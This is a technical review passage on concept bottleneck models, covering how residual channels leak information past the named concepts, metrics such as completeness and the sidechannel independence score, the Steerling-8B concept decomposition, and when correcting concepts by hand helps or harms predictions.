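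In the paper's example of a legitimate need for the residual channel, a linear head cannot compute the XOR of two known concepts by itself. The channel can encode "c1 without c2" and "c2 without c1", which the head then only has to add. An independence penalty would prevent the channel from encoding either, limiting accuracy to 75%.

The weights are ambiguous here too. If the channel contains those two combinations, the head needs no weight on either concept. If it instead contains only r = "c1 and c2", the head can compute c1 + c2 − 2r, which gives each concept a weight of 1. Both models are always right, and their answers depend only on the two concepts.

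Some models use the residual channel to choose which of several learned logic rules to apply to the concepts. When the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, a channel independent of them would select rules more or less at random.

### Residual stochastic concept bottleneck models

Marcou and colleagues keep the dependence and model it, so that correcting a concept also updates the residual. For each photograph, their network outputs a mean for each concept and residual logit and a covariance matrix describing how the logits vary together. The model draws logits from this joint Gaussian, converts them to probabilities and samples a 0 or 1 for each concept and residual unit. A linear head takes these binary values as input.

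When a person corrects all the concepts, the model replaces their logits with percentile values z_c, as Koh and colleagues did. The residual logits then have the mean

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

where μ_c and μ_r are the original means, Σ_cc is the covariance among the concepts, and Σ_rc is the covariance between residual units and concepts. Suppose there is one concept with a mean logit of −1 and one residual unit with a mean of 0.5, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Correcting the concept to a logit of 3 moves the residual's mean to 0.5 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.9. At the mean logit, the probability that the residual unit is 1 rises from 0.62 to 0.95.

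This kind of updating would make corrections work in the linear example. If the channel shared the encoder's mistake and the model accounted for this, correcting a missed red wing would change the prediction by 2 − a directly and by a through the channel, for a total of 2 whatever the value of a. The updating would not help with the XOR residual, whose covariance with the concept is zero.

The covariance describes uncertainty about a single photograph, not how concepts and residuals vary across the dataset. This is the right quantity for a correction, because the channel should change only if its error is linked to the concept's error. But a channel can duplicate a concept's information across thousands of photographs while the model assigns the two almost no covariance within any one of them. Correcting the concept then leaves the channel almost unchanged, a limitation that Marcou and colleagues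 acknowledge. Their training loss may contribute to this limitation because it includes a penalty that favours sparse dependencies.

The loss also has an intervention term, which measures task error after all concepts are set to their true labels and the residual is updated. The table shows percent accuracy with and without this term, before any corrections, on CUB and on the animal photographs of AwA2. The ordinary stochastic CBM has no residual.

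| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic CBM | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| CEM | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic CBM, no intervention term | 70.9 | 64.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Unrestricted network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |

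The residual makes little difference when the concepts are complete. With shorter concept lists, it adds 19 points on CUB and 23 on AwA2 compared with the stochastic CBM. On CUB with 22 concepts, correcting every concept raised the full model's accuracy above 90%. A linear classifier given the true concept labels reached only 84.9%, so the full model was combining the corrected concepts with information from the residual. The full model also did better than the CEM when only a few concepts had been corrected, which is more likely in practice.

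Propagation can make concept scores worse. On both versions of AwA2, their average AUC fell slightly after the first few corrections and recovered only as more followed. With the complete AwA2 list, correcting every concept still left accuracy below the 100% that a linear classifier reaches from the true labels. The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of variables. With 112 concepts and 20 residual units, the network has to produce 8,778 distinct entries for each photograph.

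The intervention term mattered more when the residual channel was larger. With 20 residual units, the model responded to corrections with or without the term. With 500 units and no intervention term, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy, even though the model could still update its residual. With the term, the larger model responded about as strongly as the smaller one. Joint modelling was therefore not enough to keep the concepts influential. The experiments varied the loss and the channel's size but did not switch off the residual updates, so they do not show how much the updates contribute.

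All of these interventions used true labels, so they share the blind spot that Zabounidis and colleagues found in correct interventions.

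## Measuring how much a prediction depends on the residual channel

The amount of information a residual channel shares with the named concepts doesn't determine how much a prediction depends on the channel. The task head can ignore a channel that copies every concept, or rely entirely on one that shares no information with them. Leakage measures don't detect either situation. For example, the energy-based CBM in *Measuring What Matters* had almost no measured leakage even though it bypasses its concepts.

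### The completeness score

Havasi and colleagues define the completeness of a concept set as

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is the information that the concept labels c provide about the task label y. The denominator is the information that the labels and the photograph x provide together. The denominator exceeds the numerator by I(y; x | c), so C is 1 exactly when the photograph provides no information about y beyond what the labels provide. If "red wing" is the only listed concept in the OR task, C = 0.311/0.811 = 0.38.

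The estimate of C compares two predictions from the same model, both made with the true concept labels. For the denominator, the channel's contents z come from the photograph as usual. For the numerator, a small extra network guesses z from the concept labels, and the model averages the head's predictions over these guesses. Each information term is H(y) minus the average loss of the corresponding prediction.

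Suppose the channel in the OR example contains the belly colour. With the photograph, the head is always right, so the denominator is the full 0.811 bits. Without the photograph, the head lacks the belly colour and its average loss is 0.5 bits, so the numerator is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

This method works only if the residual channel has learned something. If the channel carried no information after training, the two predictions would be identical and the estimate would be 1 for any concept list, however short. Checking whether the model is about as accurate as an unrestricted network would reveal this problem.

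Havasi and colleagues trained models on growing numbers of concept groups from CUB and from hospital records, and the estimate of C rose towards 1 as they added groups. When they averaged out the channel, accuracy returned to that of a model built without one. On CUB, C reached 1 while adding concepts still improved the accuracy of predictions from the true labels. They explain this by noting that a label can contain information missing from the photograph, such as the colour of a bird's hidden belly. A C of 1 therefore means that the photograph adds nothing to the labels, even if the labels don't fully determine the species.

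### The sidechannel independence score

Havasi and colleagues also present completeness as a guide to how heavily a model relies on its channel. In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, David Debot and Giuseppe Marra object that it measures what the channel adds to the concepts, not how much the head uses the channel. Their sidechannel independence score (SIS) compares two ways of running one model:

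Default mode: p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

Bottleneck mode: p(ȳ | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z) · p(y | c, z)

The sums run over all values of c and z, where c now stands for the concepts the model predicts. In bottleneck mode, z has the same distribution for every photograph, so the photograph can affect the answer only through the concepts. The score is the share of N test inputs for which both modes give the same answer:

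SIS = (1/N) · Σ 1[yₓ = ȳₓ]

In the OR example, the two modes always agree on birds with red wings. For other birds, bottleneck mode has to give one fixed answer, which matches the default answer half the time. The SIS is therefore 0.75.

Unlike completeness, the SIS needs no concept or task labels, because it only compares the model's predictions with each other. It also gives an upper bound on how much accuracy the channel can add. If the two modes agree on 90% of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

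A high SIS can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 95% of the correct answers are "no" and the head reads every answer from the channel. In bottleneck mode it would probably always answer "no", which gives an SIS of 0.95 even though the concepts have no influence. The score also doesn't measure changes in confidence that leave the answer the same.

Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to relate the measured score to its true value:

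P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2N). For 1,000 test inputs, that is 0.043, so a measured SIS of 60% has a 95% interval from 55.7% to 64.3%. The paper reports 58% to 62%, which would require about 4,600 inputs. The usual normal approximation gives ±3.0 points, which is narrower than the interval from Hoeffding's inequality but still wider than the reported one. Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs.

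### Repeating the concepts and relying on the channel

Completeness replaces the channel's contents with a guess based on the concepts, while the SIS replaces them with a value unrelated to the input. The table applies both scores to four constructed models that always answer correctly. Red wings, red bellies and forked tails occur independently, each in half of the birds. Forked tails are not on the concept list.

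| Task | Channel contains | Head uses | Information shared with concepts | C | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | Red wing | Only the concept | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Red wing | Red wing | Only the channel | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Forked tail | Forked tail | Only the channel | 0 bits | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red wing XOR red belly | "Wing without belly" and "belly without wing" | Only the channel | 1.5 bits | 1 | 0.5 |

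The lowest SIS to expect here is 0.5, because a constant answer is right half the time. Only the SIS distinguishes the models in the first two rows. For the second model, a user who inspected a linear head would find all the weight on an unnamed unit, even though the concept list is complete.

As Debot and Marra argue, disentangling the residual channel from the concepts is neither necessary nor sufficient for low reliance on it, and the first and third rows show why.

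In the XOR row, completeness (C) is 1 because the two concepts are enough to work out the answer. The SIS is still low because the linear head needs the channel to combine the concepts, and this happens inside an unlabelled network.

Debot and Marra give a similar example in which the channel produces a logic rule for each photograph and the head applies it to the concepts. For a photograph with all five concepts present, the rule might require all five, only one, or none. Each rule gives the correct answer, but the last doesn't use the concepts. C would be high in every case, but a user couldn't tell why the network produced that rule.

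They also considered using the guess made from the concepts in bottleneck mode. A linear head could then solve XOR in both modes, but only because another neural network would come between the concepts and the answer.

### Training models to rely less on the channel

The SIS counts matching answers, so small changes to a model usually leave it unchanged and it gives training no direction. Debot and Marra instead penalise the difference between the probabilities in the two modes. Training maximises

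log p(y | c, x) + α · log p(c | x) − β · D

where D is a divergence between the two modes' predictions, such as a symmetric version of the KL divergence. A larger β makes reliance on the channel more expensive. The value that replaces the channel's contents is also learned.

They tested five designs, including a linear head, a neural head and a CEM, whose concept vectors count as its residual channel. In bottleneck mode, the CEM uses the same two vectors per concept for every photograph, and only the concept's probability varies. All the heads received hard concepts, and the task loss could not change the concept predictions, which limited leakage through the concepts.

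The two datasets were CelebA and MNIST-Addition. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs, and the tasks were to predict whether a person was labelled male, young or attractive from the other attributes, which are insufficient to determine these labels. In MNIST-Addition, the concepts are two handwritten digits and the task is to predict their sum.

Without the penalty, the most accurate models relied heavily on their channels. Even models with neural heads on MNIST-Addition did so, although the head could have computed the answer from the digits alone. With the penalty, these models reached high accuracy while barely using the channel. On CelebA, reducing reliance on the channel lowered accuracy somewhat, and β controlled the trade-off.

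On MNIST-Addition, the linear model was either very accurate and fully dependent on the residual channel, or independent of the channel and very inaccurate. This is partly because the model has a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum, and no weighted sum of digit indicators can be positive for totals of 9 but negative for totals of 8 and 10. A linear head would be enough if the model instead chose the sum with the highest score. For digits d₁ and d₂, it could give each candidate sum s a score of s·(d₁ + d₂) − s²/2, which is highest when s equals d₁ + d₂.

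A model that chooses among learned logic rules also failed on this task, although it could represent the answer. Debot and Marra traced the failure to how the model learned its rules. When they supplied rules from decision trees instead, it achieved near-perfect accuracy and independence.

For the linear model on CelebA, the shift of weight from the channel's units to the named concepts reduced accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points. Weight sizes alone are weak evidence of how much a prediction depends on the channel, because a network could multiply a channel unit by ten and divide its weight by ten without changing any prediction. Such rescaling would not change the SIS.

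On the same dataset, the penalty raised the SIS of a model with a neural head more than either of two methods that encourage concept use did. One method switches the channel off at random during training, and the other trains a separate concept-based predictor alongside the channel's. Encouraging concept use is a weaker requirement than reducing reliance on the channel, because a head can use its concepts extensively and still depend on the channel.

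The comparison between penalised and unpenalised models is somewhat uneven, because penalised models used a learned replacement for the channel's contents, while unpenalised models with vector channels used the average vector. A nonlinear head may never have received a similar vector in training, so its answer could change simply because the input is unfamiliar. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the better replacement rather than the penalty.

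### An exact split in a language model

Early language models with concept bottlenecks had no residual channel. In *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) built text classifiers with 208 to 476 concepts and a linear head that received only those concepts as input. Accuracy on news articles in four classes was 94.6%, close to the 94.8% of an ordinary network. It was 89.9% without a step that corrects the concept scores used for training. This step sets a concept's score to zero for every article outside the class the concept was written for, so the corrected scores contain information about the class. Removing the residual channel therefore does not guarantee that a prediction depends on what the concepts mean.

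A model that writes text chooses among far more options. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents the model as the first that can trace any token it generates to its input, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. The model has over 33,000 known concepts, which an automatic annotator labelled in the training text, and about three times as many unknown concepts, learned without labels.

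*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the model divides its internal state h at each position:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the known concepts' vectors, each multiplied by the concept's activation, and û is the same sum for the unknown concepts. The remainder, ε, is whatever is left. The output layer is linear, so the logit of each token y splits in the same way:

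ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the token's weight vector. If the known concepts contribute 3 to the logit of "wing", the unknown concepts 2 and the remainder −1, the logit is 4.

The model computes the remainder by subtraction, so the split would be just as exact with random concept vectors. An exact split accounts for everything, but it isn't evidence that the concepts matter.

### Reconstruction and independence losses

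Three additional losses give the parts their roles. The concept loss trains the known concepts, but the labels only indicate that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, not where. The model therefore combines its activations k_t at the masked positions t, where it has to fill in missing tokens:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − k_t)

If the activations at three positions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A hundred positions with activations of 0.01 each would give almost the same result, so a model can match the label without locating the concept.

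The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones should leave over. It is the average squared distance between û and h − k̂*, where k̂* is the known part computed from the concept labels instead of the model's activations. The developers state that the remainder is zero when û reaches this target. That is true only if the known activations match the labels. Otherwise,

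ε = h − k̂ − (h − k̂*) = k̂* − k̂

and the remainder is exactly the correction for the known concepts' mistakes. If the model missed a concept, the remainder would supply it, and the prediction could be right although the concept report was wrong.

The independence loss penalises linear dependence between known and unknown concepts:

L = ‖ÛᵀK̂‖²_F / (d²(M − 1))

K̂ and Û contain the known and unknown parts at M masked positions, with their averages subtracted, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The developers chose a linear measure because the logits are a linear function of the two parts. The loss uses covariance, not correlation, so halving every unknown vector would cut the loss to a quarter without making the two parts less correlated.

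Training also randomly replaced the predicted known part with k̂* to protect the output layer from unreliable concepts. The probability of replacement started at 1 and fell to 0.5 during pretraining. It reached 0 in mid-training, a shorter second phase that also penalized dependence between the known concepts and the remainder.

### Four metrics at different scales

The developers evaluate the model with four metrics. Concept loss and independence loss are the training losses computed on new text. Concept contribution is the share of a logit's absolute size that comes from known and unknown concepts:

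(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

For "wing" in the earlier example, this is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Known concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's name and description match the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most strongly.

The developers trained autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in masked tokens, over a thousandfold range of compute. All four metrics improved with compute for both types. The developers then fitted curves to the small diffusion models' results and used the curves to forecast Steerling-8B's results, first from total compute and then from model size and amount of data separately.

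| Metric | Better if | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The paper emphasises that the independence loss was lower than the forecast from compute. But the loss was two and a half times the forecast from model size and data, even though that forecasting method fitted the small diffusion models better on all four metrics. The loss also rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, peaking at about 2.7, then fell to 1.91 by the end of pretraining and 1.55 after mid-training.

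Increasing model size mainly lowered the concept and independence losses, while adding training data mainly improved alignment (Guide Labs, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws*, 2026). With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text, so no single model size is best for all four metrics.

The concept loss of 0.002 is hard to judge without a baseline because it is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. If a typical passage had ten concepts, a model that always output each concept's overall frequency would have a loss of at most 0.003. Comparing the concept loss with the loss from these constant predictions would show how much the trained model has learned about individual passages.

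Concept contribution counts unknown concepts as well as known ones, so a model could score close to 1 even if its known concepts contributed nothing. Contributions that cancel out can also inflate the score. If the known concepts add 10 to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 10 and the remainder adds 4, the metric is 20/24 = 0.83, although the remainder accounts for the entire logit of 4. A test closer to the SIS would replace both û and ε with fixed values and count how often the model's preferred token stayed the same.

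### What a language model's rating of a concept can show

The alignment rating tests a concept's effect on the output. If a concept named "publishing" promotes words about books and editors, its name reasonably describes what happens when its activation rises. The rating does not show whether the concept is active in the right passages or how much it affects ordinary predictions. It can also miss extra information carried by the concept. The developers give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. Its most promoted words might still all be about sport.

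An average also hides how ratings vary. A mean of 3.77 could come from all concepts matching fairly well, or from 69% matching perfectly and 31% not at all. The final rating is also not independent of training, because mid-training included a loss that rewarded concepts for promoting words typical of passages with their label, though the average rating rose only from 3.73 to 3.77.

The developers acknowledge that one language model may approve another's plausible-sounding labels even if people wouldn't recognise the concept. They therefore showed people the words most typical of passages with a given label and asked them to rate possible names for the concept, without telling them who had written each name. The library's machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and two kinds of deliberately wrong but related names averaged 2.72 and 2.08. These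 ratings support the names in the concept library but don't validate the vectors that Steerling-8B learned, because the words came from labelled text and not from the model.

Adding a concept's vector to the model's internal state tests the vector more directly. The developers tried this with 72 random concepts after pretraining, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for concept presence and for quality. Adding the vector scored 1.07 for presence, compared with 0.91 for describing the concept in the prompt, but only 0.97 for quality, compared with 1.59. Roughly a third of concepts never became active however strongly the developers added their vectors, which they associate with rarer concepts. After mid-training, which included practice with added vectors, presence rose to 1.25 and quality to 1.06.

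## Correcting concepts by hand, and the dispute over harmless leakage

Researchers can use interventions to test how a model uses its concepts without estimating mutual information. They replace the predicted concepts with their true labels, a few at a time, and recompute task accuracy after each step. The plot of accuracy against the number of corrected concepts is called an intervention curve, and researchers often summarise it by the area under it.

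### Rising and falling curves

If the task head uses the concepts as their names suggest, accuracy should rise as the user corrects concept errors. But in the leaky OR model described earlier, with the head that reads only the "red wing" score, correcting "red belly" changes nothing, while correcting "red wing" makes the head wrong about a quarter of all birds. Accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 75% when the user corrects "red wing", whether that correction comes first or second.

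Almudévar and colleagues plotted such curves for CUB, AwA2 and CIFAR-10, correcting concepts either at random or starting with the most uncertain predictions. In standard CBMs, error sometimes rose once they had corrected many concepts, which they attribute to leakage. Corrections worked better in models whose heads receive only binary concepts, and best in minimal CBMs with a weak or moderate penalty on excess information. On AwA2, where every model held little extra information, the curves were nearly identical.

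Accuracy can also fall because of the replacement values. If only 5% of training photographs show a red wing, the 95th-percentile logit that usually stands for "present" lies at the border between birds with and without one, even when the encoder separates them perfectly. The head then receives a value that means "barely present", and accuracy could drop without any leakage. Almudévar and colleagues make the general point that the right replacement depends on how the logits are distributed, which the standard method largely ignores.

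Accuracy that rises as concepts are corrected doesn't rule out leakage. In Zabounidis and colleagues' experiments, supplying the true concepts raised accuracy by 14 points in a model that relied almost entirely on a residual channel for its predictions. The level of accuracy can be more informative than the increase. If "red wing" is the only listed concept in the OR task, for example, any accuracy above 75% after correction must come from other information.

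### The case against leakage

Havasi and colleagues object that training the head on soft scores corrupts the concept predictions and makes it harder to intervene on them. Almudévar and colleagues explain why a correction can have unintended effects. If a "red wing" score also encodes the background, replacing it changes the information the head receives about both the wing and the background, and the user cannot predict the combined effect.

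The other objection is that a user should be able to tell from the list of concepts why the model gave its answer. If the head also uses information hidden in the scores, the list no longer accounts for the answer, and Parisini and colleagues warn that such a model only appears interpretable.

In an experiment by Almudévar and colleagues, models had to name the shape of a coloured 3D object in an image, and the listed concepts were weak predictors of it. A standard CBM was still 100% accurate, but a minimal CBM with a strong penalty reached only 30.1%, so nearly all of the standard model's success came from information that its concepts don't describe. The standard model's representations also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, while the minimal CBM's removed none.

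### When leakage counts as benign

Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from such drops in accuracy. Since concept lists are usually incomplete, a model without leakage will usually be inaccurate, and people will not use it. Generating concepts automatically doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. The method also requires concepts that can be described in words and a large pretrained model that covers the subject.

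The proposal is to permit leakage that leaves corrections intact. It assumes that each concept representation ĉᵢ has two parts: c̄ᵢ, which an intervention replaces, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. With R for all the residuals together and the subscript −i for all concepts except i, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

Sufficiency: I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Localisation: I(y; c̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

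Sufficiency means that the residual contains all the information about the task that the photograph provides beyond the concept labels. Localisation means that the replaceable part of a representation gives the head as much information about the task as the concept label would.

In the earlier linear example, the target is y = 2c + u, where c is a red wing and u is an unlisted forked tail, and the residual is r = ac + u. Sufficiency holds for every a, because c and r together determine u, and both sides equal 1 bit. Localisation requires I(y; ĉ | r) to equal I(y; c), which is 1 bit. The left side is 1 bit when a = 0, but only 0.5 bits when a = 1 and 0 when a = 2, because the residual then reveals some or all of the wing colour. Only a = 0 satisfies localisation, and this is the residual that gives "red wing" its correct weight.

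The condition is too strict when a concept and a missing property interact. In the OR task, suppose "red wing" is the only listed concept and the residual contains exactly the belly colour. A head that computes OR from the two is right whenever the wing score is right, so correcting the wing score can only help. Yet I(y; ĉ | r) is 0.5 bits and I(y; c) is 0.311 bits, so localisation fails by 0.189 bits. Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage a necessary condition for a model to be accurate and respond well to corrections. Unless "≈" allows a gap of this size, the OR task is a counterexample to that claim.

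### Training on fully corrected concepts

Leaky models differ in how they respond to corrections. With 22 CUB concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that CEMs and CBMs with a few unlabelled units gained about as much from corrections as an independently trained CBM, or more. Other leaky models, including a CEM trained without random interventions, did not improve or got worse. With all 112 concepts, every leaky model improved, though the CEM trained without random interventions improved only slightly.

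The explanation offered is that the responsive models practised on corrected concepts during training. Espinosa Zarlenga makes this practice explicit with an additional loss,

L_int = average of L_y(f(g(x | c)), y)

where g(x | c) is the set of representations after every concept has its true label. The ordinary joint loss stays in place, and a weight λ_int sets the importance of the new term. It requires one more pass through the head and lengthened the training of a CEM by about 10%.

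This loss rewards sufficiency. Suppose that corrections leave the residual R untouched and that the head is flexible enough to make the best possible prediction. The lowest loss it can reach is then

H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c)

Training cannot change H(y | c), so it can lower the loss further only by raising I(y; R | c). In the OR task with one listed concept, the minimum loss is 0.5 bits if the residual is empty and 0 if it contains the belly colour.

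The derivation doesn't apply to a model that stores extra information in the concept scores, because correcting a score overwrites that information. On a version of AwA2 with nine concepts, jointly trained soft CBMs with the new loss were more accurate than independently trained ones before any correction, but their accuracy fell with the first corrections.

L_int does not directly reward localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that localisation arises anyway because networks tend to learn simple solutions. During training on corrected concepts, the head already receives the true wing colour in a known place, and using it there is simpler than learning a second copy somewhere in the residual.

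In support of this conjecture, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an opaque network with L_int but no loss for predicting concepts. During training, the true labels of 22 concepts replaced the outputs of 22 chosen neurons. Corrections then improved the network's accuracy, and the neurons' own outputs predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. The loss had made the neurons correspond to concepts, though much more weakly than ordinary concept training does.

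### A hybrid model with 500 extra units

The main test of the defence compares two models on CUB with 22 concepts. One is an independently trained CBM, which should leak very little. The other is a hybrid that adds 500 unlabelled units to the bottleneck and is trained with L_int at a weight of 5.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

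The hybrid also had a larger area under its intervention curve. That comparison favours it somewhat, because Espinosa Zarlenga chose the weight of L_int using the same area on validation data. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent CBM was with all 22 concepts corrected, which indicates that it used information outside the concept labels.

Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the two models use the concepts in the same way. Both have linear heads, so each species has a weight for every input. On average, the hybrid and the independent CBM shared 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for a species. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM. The pattern held for lists of other lengths. Since the hybrid could have given its largest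 weights to any of 522 inputs, Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to call it less interpretable than the independent CBM.

The overlap shows that both heads rank the named concepts similarly, but a top-five list ignores the sum of the small weights. Suppose the head for "crow" gives each of five concepts a weight of 2 and each of the 500 unlabelled units a weight of 0.1. The concepts fill the top five places and add at most 10 to the crow score. If the units average 1 on photographs of crows, together they add 50. The unit weights also depend on the arbitrary scale of the units, as in any residual channel.

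The accuracies show that the extra information matters. The hybrid must be right and the independent CBM wrong on at least 25.7% of photographs, although their concept scores are about equally good. Replacing the 500 units with fixed values and counting the changed answers, as the sidechannel independence score does, would directly measure how much the hybrid depends on those units.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with an incomplete concept list cannot fully explain its predictions either. This confuses explaining the model's prediction with explaining the bird's true species, which an incomplete list cannot do. A hard CBM with 22 concepts computes its prediction from those concepts alone, so a user can reconstruct it exactly, even when it is wrong. The hybrid gives the user more correct predictions, but the user cannot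 reconstruct them from the concepts. Critics of leakage care about reconstruction, which concept AUC and intervention curves do not measure.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga among them, showed that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

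where R_S is the average task loss after correcting the concepts in S, with the residual held fixed, and R_∅ is the loss with no corrections. A positive value means that the corrections made predictions worse. Harm is partial if S leaves out some of the listed concepts, and endpoint harm if S includes them all.

Their Theorem 1 states that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof uses the XOR residual described earlier, with target c + bu, residual r = ĉ XOR u and an encoder that gets c wrong with probability p. Correcting a wrong concept score then makes the head get u wrong.

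Localisation holds because y determines c, and y and r together determine ĉ. Both I(y; c) and I(y; ĉ | r) are therefore 1 bit. Sufficiency nearly holds, because someone who knows c and r can recover u except when the encoder was wrong. The residual therefore falls short of 1 bit by the entropy of the encoder's errors. The table gives the results for three choices of p and b.

| Encoder error rate p | b | Sufficiency gap (bits) | Squared error before correction | Squared error after correction |
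|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.469 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 30 | 0.081 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 300 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 90 |

The harm grows while the gap shrinks only because raising b also increases the target's variance. In the last row, that variance is about 22,500, so an average squared error of 90 is only 0.4% of it. Relative to the variance, the harm in this construction is always below 4p, so it disappears as the encoder improves. But at any error rate, each time the user fixes a real mistake, the prediction's error grows from 1 to b.

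The theorem is stronger evidence against the two conditions than against L_int. The example has a single concept, so correcting it is a full correction, and the loss would penalise this residual heavily. Storing u directly would reduce the loss to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga had also written that no property of the representations could guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the head.

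### Correcting only some of the concepts

With more than one concept, L_int can also miss errors that appear after only some of the corrections, because it tests the model only after all of them. Suppose the task is to decide whether exactly one of a bird's wing and belly is red, and poor light makes the encoder miss both red patches on the same bird. The scores (0, 0) give the right answer, "no". Correcting the wing gives (1, 0) and the wrong answer, "yes". Correcting the belly as well gives (1, 1) and "no" again. The full-intervention loss is zero, but a user who stops after the first correction gets a wrong answer. This model has no leakage, so a dip in the middle of an intervention curve does not prove that a model leaks.

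Users of a model with a hundred concepts will rarely check them all. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, L(S ∪ {i}) − L(S))

L(S) is the task loss for one photograph after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. There are too many possible steps to test them all, so training draws five at random for each batch of photographs, with early and late corrections equally likely. The penalty can change the residual and the head but not the concept scores, because the encoder might otherwise learn worse scores, which would make the corrections look better.

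They first trained 10,500 small models on synthetic data with five known concepts and between two and 15 unknown ones. With only five known concepts, they could check all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders. Without L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. L_int made full correction beneficial on average, but partial harm remained. Adding L_mono cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders increased with the importance of the unknown concepts, but the size of the largest partial harm did not.

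For CUB, they drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts from the original 312 attributes, using the labels for individual photographs. For each list they trained three hybrids with 32 residual units and tested them on the same 512 random orders of correction. In hybrids trained without L_int or the monotonic loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. In those trained with L_int, it lowered the task loss by 0.0019. The table shows the effect of adding the monotonic loss.

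| | L_int only | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each model's largest partial harm | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders that pass through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of concept scores | 0.156 | 0.146 |

Less complete lists again led to more harm. The hybrids without either loss had a species accuracy of 77.9% and a concept error of 0.141, so L_int made the concept scores less accurate here, and L_mono only partly reversed this.

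All of these changes in loss are very small. A reduction of 0.0019 means that correcting 50 concepts multiplied the probability of the right species by a geometric mean of about 1.002. Such a small improvement suggests that the head hardly used the concepts. Noisy labels for individual photographs may be one reason. A head that ignored its concepts would have zero harm in every order and a monotonic loss of zero, so harm figures need to appear next to the improvement from corrections. The share of harmful orders, by contrast, can exaggerate harm because it counts any increase in loss above 0.00000001.

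Verghese and colleagues point out that they sampled corrections at random, while real users choose which concepts to check. Some random combinations may also describe birds that could not exist.

### How people use editable concepts

Every experiment so far used true labels as corrections, but people intervene differently. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave CBMs to 12 people with expertise in dermatology, who diagnosed skin conditions, and to 104 lay people, who played blackjack. Some participants could change the concept scores with sliders. Only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders used them. They made 243 changes, and Furby and colleagues classified 83 of them as corrections of errors. In the rest, players seemed to be unsure or to be exploring how the model would respond. Just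 29 changes altered the model's suggested move.

Participants who saw concepts agreed with the model more often, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. The groups were small, with about 13 players each, and none worked entirely without a model.

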